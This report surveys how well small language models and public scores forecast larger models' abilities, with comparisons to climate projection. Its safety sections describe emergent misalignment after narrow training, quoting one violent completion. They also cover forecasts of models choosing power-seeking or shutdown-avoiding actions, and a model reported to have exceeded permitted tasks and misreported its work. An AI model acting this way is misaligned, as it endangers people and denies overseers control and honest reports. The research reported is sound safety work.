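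The two simpler kinds of hint were also unreliable on the Delphi ladder. Models below 10²² FLOPs solved at most 12% of the problems even when they could see the whole solution apart from the answer. Forecasts from hidden-word hints were much too low and those from partial-solution hints were much too high, although the average of the two was fairly accurate. On three tests, across the Delphi ladder and four families of finished models, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

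The method requires a family of models trained in a consistent way and a verified solution to every problem. The teacher method also requires access to both models' token scores, and a teacher that is better at the task and splits text into the same tokens. For Delphi, the teacher was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which was given the solution. The researchers collected more than 200,000 answers from each small model. Their forecasts were poor when they used models from within the Qwen and Gemma families as teachers.

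Van Adrichem and colleagues also had the 10²³-FLOP model available while they developed the method. They kept its scores out of the fit but did not register their prediction in advance. GSM8K is the only benchmark on which they tried the method with a true model ladder. The method has not yet predicted an ability that no existing model has, and worked solutions to problems at that level would be hard to obtain.

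### Are sudden abilities real?

Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities are absent in small models and appear in larger ones, so researchers could not predict them by extrapolating from small models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sharp rises in scores often come from the scoring method rather than a sudden change in the model. In the 50-token example, the chance of getting each token right improves steadily, but the all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then climbs. If researchers give partial credit instead, the sharp rise can disappear.

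The experiments with hints support this reply. Without hints, the Delphi models' GSM8K scores stayed at the floor until about 10²² FLOPs. When the models could see half the words of each solution, every model of at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7%, and larger models generally did better. The small models therefore differed in ability even though their scores without hints were almost the same.

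Changing the score doesn't remove every jump, though. Lourie and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". Du and colleagues (2024) found that an ability appears only once a model's loss falls below a certain threshold. If that is right, a forecaster with models on only one side of the threshold will miss the change even with a smooth measure.

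It is also unclear what a better measure of weak models should capture. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. They ranked them by average score and by the share of questions each solved at least once in several attempts. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.62 with five attempts but only 0.05 with 50. Models that score this low may have no single order of ability.

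Even when the scoring method causes the jump, the jump matters in practice. A program that is 95% correct usually doesn't run, so a company can't sell it. Forecasters can use Schaeffer and colleagues' argument to choose a measure that changes more smoothly, but they still have to convert the result into the score that matters, and small errors can have large effects in that conversion.

### When a better score hides worse forecasts

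Pass-or-fail scoring can hide a decline as well as gradual progress. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked language models to forecast quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop, such as cases in an epidemic. The models gave a range of possible values for each quantity, and the researchers compared two ways of scoring these forecasts. The continuous score measures the whole range against the outcome and penalises a forecast more the further it is from the truth. The threshold score only tests whether a model correctly judged the chance of exceeding a set level.

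One set of questions came from simulated games in which computer players build empires. For the most distant forecasts, more capable models did worse on the continuous score, with a rank correlation between capability and performance of −0.42 across 28 models. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, the correlation was +0.45. A developer who saw only the second result would have expected larger models to keep improving.

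The cause was mainly the upper end of the models' ranges. More capable models followed the growth more closely and allowed for much higher values, so they were further off when the growth stopped. In simulated epidemics, the correlation was −0.62, but it was +0.61 when the researchers replaced the accelerating growth with steady growth and kept the sudden drop. A threshold score mostly does not show the problem, because forecasts of ten thousand and a million cases can both be on the wrong side of a threshold of one thousand.

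Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, including 1,339 measles seasons in American states before the vaccine. In one forecast of 1980s Brazilian inflation, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, then gave a central estimate about seven million times too high.

The range for the −0.42 correlation is −0.72 to −0.02, so the effect in the games may be small. Most of the models also came from different companies and differed in much more than size. To separate the causes, the researchers compared four versions of Llama 3.1, with 70 or 405 billion parameters and with or without post-training. Both the larger size and the post-training made the errors worse. However, when the researchers told the models that the numbers were COVID-19 cases in a named country, the more capable models did better again. Naming the country didn't help with hyperinflation.

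## Do small-model results carry over to later training and to safety?

A forecast of pre-training loss describes a model that few customers use, because post-training comes next. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training algorithm rewards successful attempts. Many products also connect the model to tools such as search engines, which further change what it can do.

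Later training can greatly change a model's score without any change in pre-training compute. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pre-trained model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME mathematics competition. The reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much compute as the pre-training, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

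DeepSeek called this first model R1-Zero. It built the released version, DeepSeek-R1, in stages that alternated between imitating selected examples and reinforcement learning:

| Stage | AIME mathematics | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General answers (AlpacaEval win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| Imitating a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
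| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| Imitating a broader set of examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

All five versions come from the same pre-trained model, yet their scores on one measure range from 25 to 88%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that scaling laws for pre-training treat the model's later use as fixed, while those for later training treat the starting model as fixed. Anyone forecasting a finished product needs both kinds of law. The paper studies the two stages together in chess, where researchers can train a model on human games, improve it with reinforcement learning and check every move exactly.

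### Learning from rewards

DeepSeek's algorithm has the model answer each question 16 times. For mathematics, a program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward *r*. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

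Results from small models may not carry over to reinforcement learning, partly because a small model may never solve the hard problems in a collection and so can't learn from them, while a larger model that solves them occasionally can. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) gives another reason why reinforcement learning is harder to predict than pre-training. Developers choose the pre-training text in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own training data, so any change in how it learns also changes that data.

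### Forecasting a reinforcement-learning run

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) looking for a predictable recipe. They trained models on mathematics problems, held back 1,000 problems for testing, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on those:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the pass rate after *C* GPU-hours, *R*₀ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling the run approaches. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 25% with a ceiling of 65%, and *B* is 1, its pass rate reaches 45% at *M*, 57% at four times *M* and 61% at nine times *M*.

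In the main test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results stayed close to the curve, and the pass rate levelled off near 65%, compared with a predicted ceiling of 64.5%. They also fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, and it stayed accurate up to 45,000. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings that differed by up to 1.5 percentage points in either direction, so the researchers treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

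A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, did much worse than the S-shaped curve. Fitted to the first half of the main run, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the researchers left out more of the early results, its predicted ceiling fell to 74%, while the S-shaped curve still gave 64.5%. The two formulas become nearly identical at high compute, but most of the available data comes from earlier in the run, where they differ.

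The forecast also covers a much shorter range than those for pre-training loss. Marin extrapolated by a factor of about 300 from smaller models to a larger one, whereas Khatri and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of two or three along a single run. Developers can use their method to decide whether to continue a run, but only after completing a substantial part of it. They can also use it to compare recipes, because one that looks better early on can level off at lower performance. Runs with small batches, for example, learned faster at first but then fell behind.

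The curve applies only if the recipe stays stable and unchanged. The researchers' starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's answers were too long and got cut off. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of Guo and colleagues' paper, reports that DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 training steps, and that the model's performance jumped. A curve fitted to the earlier steps could not have predicted this jump.

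Even a correct forecast may not describe the abilities users care about. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising after scores on separate tests had stalled.

### From one model to another

Khatri and colleagues leave scaling laws that span model sizes to future work, but one of their experiments shows how results from a small model can mislead. They tested calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision. In an early recipe, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling from 52% to 61%. In their final recipe, it made little difference to that model, so a developer might have dropped it to save effort. The extra precision did help Scout, but Scout differs in architecture as well as size, so size may not be the reason.

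*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test that extrapolates across model sizes. The researchers used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to fit a formula for dividing a training budget, including how many training environments to use. They then applied it to a 14-billion-parameter model with four times the largest compute budget used in the fit. The formula's division gave a success rate of about 51% over three seeds, compared with 42.9% for a simple division and 47.3% for one adapted from Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for pre-training.

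That is good evidence that small models can guide decisions about a larger one, but it doesn't forecast the larger model's score. Beating two alternatives also doesn't show that the division was the best possible. *IsoCompute Playbook* likewise finds that general trends carry over between models but exact settings do not. The best number of attempts for a model to make at each problem rises with compute, but the exact number depends on the model, the number of problems and their difficulty.

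Results can also fail to carry over between models of similar size. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

To find out why, the researchers compared the Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Relying on fewer strategies helps on a new task only if those strategies work there. Cheng and colleagues also tested whether curves fitted early in training predicted later scores, and found that the curves' reliability varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

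A single score can hide part of this change. After training, models usually solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer when allowed 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model could rarely do before training, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. A developer who tested only first attempts on mathematics would not have predicted that success with 1,024 attempts would usually fall but would rise on BoxNet.

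### Small models that learn from a larger one

In one case at DeepSeek, the best training method depended on the size of the model. The company trained several smaller models on reasoning produced with the help of its large one, a technique called distillation. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, these models did better than the versions their original developers had trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to one of the smaller base models, which did worse than the same model trained on the large model's answers.

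A laboratory that had run only the small experiment might have concluded that reinforcement learning was the worse method. That conclusion would have been of little use for its largest model, because a frontier company may have no stronger model to copy. Reinforcement learning had also produced the reasoning that the small models imitated. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, though, because the large and small models came from different developers and had different pre-training.

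It also doesn't show that small models can't benefit from reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model improved steadily with reinforcement learning after first imitating worked reasoning. But imitation can also make a model worse at other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained their two models on answers from a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse at every kind of task outside mathematics, while the smaller Qwen model got worse at many but improved on some. They suggest that the smaller Qwen model lost less because the larger one came from the same family.

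### Harmful behaviour after narrow training

Safety researchers want to know whether harmful behaviour in a small model predicts similar behaviour in a larger one. They have measured emergent misalignment, for example, in models of different sizes. It occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 openly available models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. The secure-code copy was a control, since any further training can weaken a model's safeguards. Both copies completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code copy of the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1,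 completed that opening with "end the friendship", while the insecure-code copy described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is harmless. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code copy scored than the control, for two random seeds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
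|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | None significant | None significant |

Only two of the 12 models showed the effect with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between size and severity was 0.67. Someone who had tested only small models would probably have missed the problem, and might even have expected larger models to be safer. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Dickson and colleagues in which larger models were less misaligned across a range of 1 to 32 billion parameters, though the trend was not statistically significant.

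The result depends on what the models learn and which behaviour the researchers measure. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they trained became more harmful, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. Small models would have revealed this problem but understated it. Small models also gave some warning about honesty. After training on insecure code, Llama-3.1-8B did significantly worse on a test of truthfulness with both seeds, even though it showed no general shift towards harmful answers.

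Thirteen models are too few to establish a scaling law, and the correlation for code comes mainly from the largest ones. GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. The large and small models also differ in ways other than size, and models that started out better behaved tended to deteriorate more. Comparing sizes within one family removes some of these differences. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which medical training made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model give misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with 0 to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

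The length of training also matters. After 8 of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task but still showed no significant misalignment. Comparing it with a small model at that point would have shown no difference.

Measurements of misalignment are less standardised than measurements of loss. The original study of the effect found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions its researchers had selected, but 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the rate also depends on who or what judges the answers and on the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. They tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. A curve fitted to the overall rate could therefore be accurate but miss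 a change from one kind of harm to another.

Researchers have an advantage here that they lack in pre-training. Schreiber and Goldstein's training took only about 40 steps, so they could run it directly on a 671-billion-parameter model instead of extrapolating, though only because somebody had already built that model.

### Rare behaviour in a model that already exists

Tests can also miss a behaviour because it is rare. A developer may test a model with a thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate what behaviours will appear over the larger number of queries.

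They start with the fact that a model can give different answers to the same query. Even if it refuses a dangerous request almost every time, it may comply once in 10,000 attempts. For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability *p* of the unwanted behaviour, then convert it into a score:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events, suggests that the highest score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

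Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The negative log of that chance, −ln *p*, falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a chance of about 5%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%. The developer can therefore predict that some query will often produce the behaviour before seeing one that does.

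Small probabilities also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. In a wider set of tests, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

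A second set of tests gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which might increase its power or prevent a shutdown. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned action were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when the model had never favoured that action in the smaller test, which is when a developer would most need the forecast.

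This kind of extrapolation extends to more queries of the same model, so it doesn't predict how a larger model would behave. It also assumes that later queries will resemble the test queries, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. Engineers make a similar assumption when they estimate a once-in-1,000-years flood from a century of river records. Their estimate can fail if the climate changes, just as the extrapolation can fail if the model changes.

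### Problems found in GPT-6.1 Astra

Testing a new model directly can reveal safety problems, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026, but shelved it in September. In internal tests, the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

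Jain said the model had become less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* does not identify. Persistence is useful in a model that works without supervision, but OpenAI could not have learned from a forecast of greater persistence whether the model would also stay within its instructions.

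None of this coverage mentions an attempt to predict the model's behaviour from smaller ones, so the episode is not evidence that such a forecast failed. OpenAI also hasn't said how much of the problem came from the model's size and how much from its later training. To separate the two, it would have to give models of several sizes the same later training and the same safety tests.

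## What can be inferred from finished models alone?

Most people who want to forecast AI can't run the experiments described so far. A company can train a ladder of models with its own recipe, but a government, a university or an independent forecaster usually sees only the models that companies release. Those models differ in size, training text, method and date, so the effect of each is hard to separate. Climate scientists face the same difficulty because several causes have changed together on Earth.

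Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that most researchers lack the compute to train a series of models of increasing size, and that public model families usually come in only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable fit. Pooling the families would provide more models, but compute is a poor scale for comparing them. In their data, the multilingual model BLOOM used about 330 times as much compute as Microsoft's small model Phi-1.5, yet it scored 31% on the MMLU exam questions and Phi-1.5 scored 44%. Part of the reason is that Phi's developers trained it on text written by another model, and its compute figure excludes the compute used to generate that text.

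### From public scores to a prediction

Ruan and colleagues' solution is an observational scaling law, which analysts fit to models that others have already trained. Ruan's team first gathered the scores of 77 pre-trained models from 21 families on eight common tests, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Most of the scores came from public leaderboards.

Because a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others, the researchers could reduce the eight scores to a few underlying abilities. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first sum captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The first is close to an average of all the tests, so they call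 it general ability. The other two put more weight on reasoning and on programming.

Within a family, each ability *S* rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute *C*:

*S* = θ log *C* + ν

Every family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently its recipe turns compute into ability. The lines fitted general ability well, with an *R*² above 0.9.

To predict a harder task, the researchers combined the three abilities in an S-shaped curve:

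score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)), where *x* = β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃ + α

The β values and α are the same for every family, so a weak model from one company can help to predict a strong model from another. The researchers also translated *x* into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to do equally well. For a task that involves unscrambling words, the result was

*x* = 2.00 log₁₀ *C* − 6.11

with *C* in units of 10²¹ FLOPs. The smallest Llama 2 model took 84 of these units, which gives a predicted score of 9%. Ten times the compute gives 43%, and a hundred times gives 85%.

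In the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than that smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of the other 30. The three abilities gave much better predictions than compute did on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The method also used weaker models' scores to closely predict GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps.

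The researchers registered their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up. Those for GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems, were somewhat off when the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

These predictions are less ambitious than Marin's forecast for Delphi, because the formula needs a trained model's scores on the simple tests to predict its score on the harder one. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, an analyst would also have to guess its family's θ and ν, and a new recipe can change both.

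### More models, less control

The method lets outsiders learn from many more models. It requires no training and works for models whose compute is secret. It can also work with few models, since 12 well-chosen ones gave nearly the same curves as all 47. Fits to a single family were erratic by comparison. When Ruan and colleagues used only the Qwen1.5 or OPT family, each fit predicted one task accurately and another poorly.

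Outsiders still depend on companies for some of the data. For the GPT and Claude models, the researchers had to take most of the simple test scores from the companies' own publications, and the companies may not all have run the tests the same way.

The larger drawback is that the method can't separate causes. Programming scores weighed heavily in the formulas for agents, and Ruan and colleagues describe programming ability as driving agent performance. A developer might conclude that training on more code would produce better agents. But companies that train on a lot of code may also have larger budgets or better post-training, and the formula would look the same if those were the cause. Researchers using a ladder can test the idea directly by training the same models with and without the code, as Magnusson and colleagues did with some of their data recipes.

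### A boundary that moves

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how high a model can score after post-training, given its pre-training compute. They combined about 5,000 existing evaluations with 2,000 new ones, covering models from 2022 to 2026. For each test, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models at any level of compute should fall on or below.

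An ordinary fit would run through the middle of the scores. To get an upper boundary instead, the researchers penalised errors unequally:

penalty = 0.98 × distance, for a model above the curve

penalty = 0.02 × distance, for a model below it

A model above the curve therefore counts 49 times as much as one the same distance below, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models exceed it. The researchers didn't use the highest score at each level of compute because a single unusual model could set it. One modified version of a small Llama model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of reasoning puzzles, while the next-best version scored 36%.

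To see whether the boundary lasts, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next:

| Test | Subject | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOPs | Stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Less so, mainly in the earliest comparison |
| BBH | Reasoning puzzles | 70% | Yes |
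| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about stories | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

On the four stable tests, the share of later models on or below the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The researchers also evaluated models released up to March 2026, and the leaderboard curves still held as upper limits, except in mathematics.

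This is weaker evidence of predictability than it may seem, because the researchers compared periods only over the range of compute that both covered, and so did not test whether the curve extends to larger models. Most of the periods were also only three months long. On average across the six tests, the share of later models below the curve missed its target by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute.

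The boundary for mathematics rose so quickly that any fit to it was soon out of date. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates in their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro boundary could rise at a fixed model size yet stay stable at fixed compute because developers now train small models on far more text, which takes more compute. That can't fully explain the mathematics results, because that boundary also rose at fixed compute.

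Other possible causes include better post-training, more mathematics in the training text, imitation of stronger models and leaked test questions. All of them became more plausible over the same few years, so a model's date is a proxy for a mixture of causes.

Forecasts can go wrong when compute and training recipes improve together, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points to a score, and each year's better recipes add 15. A 2024 model trained with 10²³ FLOPs scores 30%, and a 2025 model trained with 10²⁴ scores 55%. An analyst with only these two models might credit all 25 points to compute and predict 80% for a 2025 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs. The true score would be 65%. A developer could avoid the mistake by training one more model with the 2025 recipe and 10²³ FLOPs. It would score 45%, showing that the recipe added 15 points and the compute added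 10.

With thousands of models, analysts can include the date in their formula, as Zhang and colleagues did in the analysis by size. That works poorly if compute rises with date, and even when it works, it lumps everything else that changed over time into one trend.

The same problem can hide a real effect of compute. Among the leading commercial models that Zhang and colleagues examined, scores on graduate-level science rose clearly with compute, but scores on two mathematics tests did not. When Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed, however, their models' scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test, rose with compute predictably enough to forecast the scores of larger runs. The commercial models probably showed no such pattern in mathematics because recent ones with better training did as well as older ones with more compute.

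### Telling the causes apart

Climate scientists have two ways to separate causes that act together. One is to simulate history with and without human influence. The other is to look for fingerprints, the distinct patterns that different causes leave. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Aerosols have their strongest effects near and downwind of the places that emit them. Scientists can therefore treat the observed change as a sum:

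observed change = *a* × greenhouse pattern + *b* × aerosol pattern + *c* × natural pattern + chance variation

They take the patterns from climate models and estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from observations. If *a* is clearly above zero, the greenhouse pattern is present in the record. The method can still work when a model gets the strength of a response wrong, because *a* can correct for that, but the shape of the pattern has to be about right.

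AI analysts have only hints of what patterns different causes leave in models' abilities. Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying abilities explained about 95% of the variation across their six tests, but only the one that explained the most rose clearly with compute. A gain in either of the others would therefore suggest a cause besides compute. A gain in the first wouldn't show that compute was the cause, since better training text could raise it too. No theory of training predicts what pattern each cause should leave, as physics predicts that greenhouse gases will cool the stratosphere.

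Analysts can also look for natural experiments. The AIME 2025 mathematics problems became public in February 2025, so models released earlier could not have trained on them. Zhang and colleagues used this date to look for leaked questions, with an older test, MATH-500, as the comparison:

logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if released after the problems, otherwise 0)

The logit function stretches scores near 0 and 100%, which makes the relationship closer to linear. If later models had memorised the AIME problems, they would do better on AIME than expected from their MATH-500 scores, and γ would be positive. Among 90 models, the estimate of γ was positive, but a gap that large could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.15). As with the change in ship fuel, the event had a clear date, but its effect, if any, was too small to separate from other influences.

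### How far open ladders reach

Some groups release whole ladders of models of increasing size, which gives outsiders one remedy that climate scientists lack. The Pythia family has models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) released 255 models, 85 trained on each of three text collections. Even if every run had used the largest budget, 10²⁰ FLOPs, the set would have taken about a quarter as much compute as the largest Delphi model.

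Those models show an effect of training text that a comparison of finished commercial models would hide. When trained on a collection with many academic and legal documents, the smallest models had a loss 29% higher on humanities questions than on science and engineering questions, and the gap shrank to within 5% at 10²⁰ FLOPs. On a collection of filtered web pages, the gap shrank only from 21% to 12%. Held and colleagues used the same training recipe for both collections, so the difference comes from the text.

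Forecasters can also combine an open ladder with finished models. Marin's team forecast Delphi's test scores in two steps, as Meta did for Llama 3, according to the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. The team first used the ladder to predict the probability of correct answers from compute, so differences between recipes didn't affect that step. It then used other developers' models to predict scores from that probability.

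The second step assumes that probability and score are related in the same way for every developer, and the evidence is mixed. Held and colleagues found that their MMLU curve also fitted Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, which they had left out of the fit. But when Hu and colleagues applied standard curves to Pythia and to a model with a different architecture, the errors were about four times as large as on new runs of the models used in the fit. One likely reason is that Held's group measured loss on the test's own answers, while Hu's used average loss on web text, which predicts scores poorly across developers.

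The largest open ladders are still far smaller than commercial models. The table compares them with Microsoft AI's MAI-Base-1 (2026), which used roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in its main training phase, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (2024), which used 3.8 × 10²⁵. Both developers have published enough to work out the compute.

| Open ladder | Compute of its largest model (FLOPs) | MAI-Base-1 used | Llama 3.1 used |
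|---|---|---|---|
| Held and colleagues | 10²⁰ | 60,000 times as much | 380,000 times as much |
| Pythia | 2.2 × 10²² | 290 times as much | 1,800 times as much |
| Delphi | 10²³ | 60 times as much | 380 times as much |

The gap between Delphi and the frontier is therefore at least 380-fold, and probably larger, since the Llama figure is two years old. Nobody outside the companies can give an exact number. Ruan and colleagues had no compute figures for any of the GPT or Claude models they studied.

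A factor of 380 is not much larger than the factor of 300 over which Marin's loss forecast succeeded, so outsiders may be able to predict the loss of a Delphi-style model as large as Llama 3.1. But a company's own model will use different text, a different architecture and different settings, and outsiders can't learn from the ladder how much those differences matter.

Delphi's models also stop at pre-training. Zhang and colleagues found that pre-trained models were already close to the upper boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and following instructions. An open ladder without post-training is therefore least informative about the abilities that have changed most. Researchers can add their own post-training to Delphi, but that would test their own method, and only the company can run the same experiment with the method it actually uses.

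## Whose forecasts have held up when scored?

Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model came within 0.2% of the final loss, while James Hansen's best-known climate projection overestimated the next three decades of warming by about 50%. This doesn't mean AI is easier to forecast than climate, because Marin's team chose the compute and recipe for its run, while Hansen had to guess future emissions. Much of a model's loss is also irreducible, which makes a small percentage error easier to achieve.

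### Terms for a fair comparison

A fair comparison has to account for what the forecasters knew. If they had to predict emissions or budgets as well as the response to them, an error may come from either prediction. The comparison should also consider how far each forecast reached beyond its data and how many independent outcomes have tested it. Twenty projections checked against the same thirty years provide much less evidence than twenty separate tests, because one unusual decade can make all of them look better or worse. It also matters whether the predicted quantity is important in itself or useful only as a step towards something else.

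| Forecast | Inputs | Reach | Independent outcomes | Does the quantity matter in itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of one specified model | Chosen by the developer | About 300 times the compute, for Delphi | One per large run | Very little |
| Global warming over decades | Future emissions unknown | 16 to 40 years, for the projections below | One Earth | Yes |
| Next year's global temperature | Mostly known | One year | One per year | Yes |
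| Best score by any AI system by a date | Compute, recipe and release dates unknown | One to several years | One per test, partly related | Depends on the test |

### Climate projections since 1970

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched the literature for early projections that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels. They found 14 in 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993, and added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports, for a total of 17. They left a projection from the IPCC's 2007 report out of the main count because ten years of observations were too few to test it. They compared each projection with the temperatures observed from its publication until 2017 or the end of the projection, so none of the modellers could have adjusted a model to fit those temperatures.

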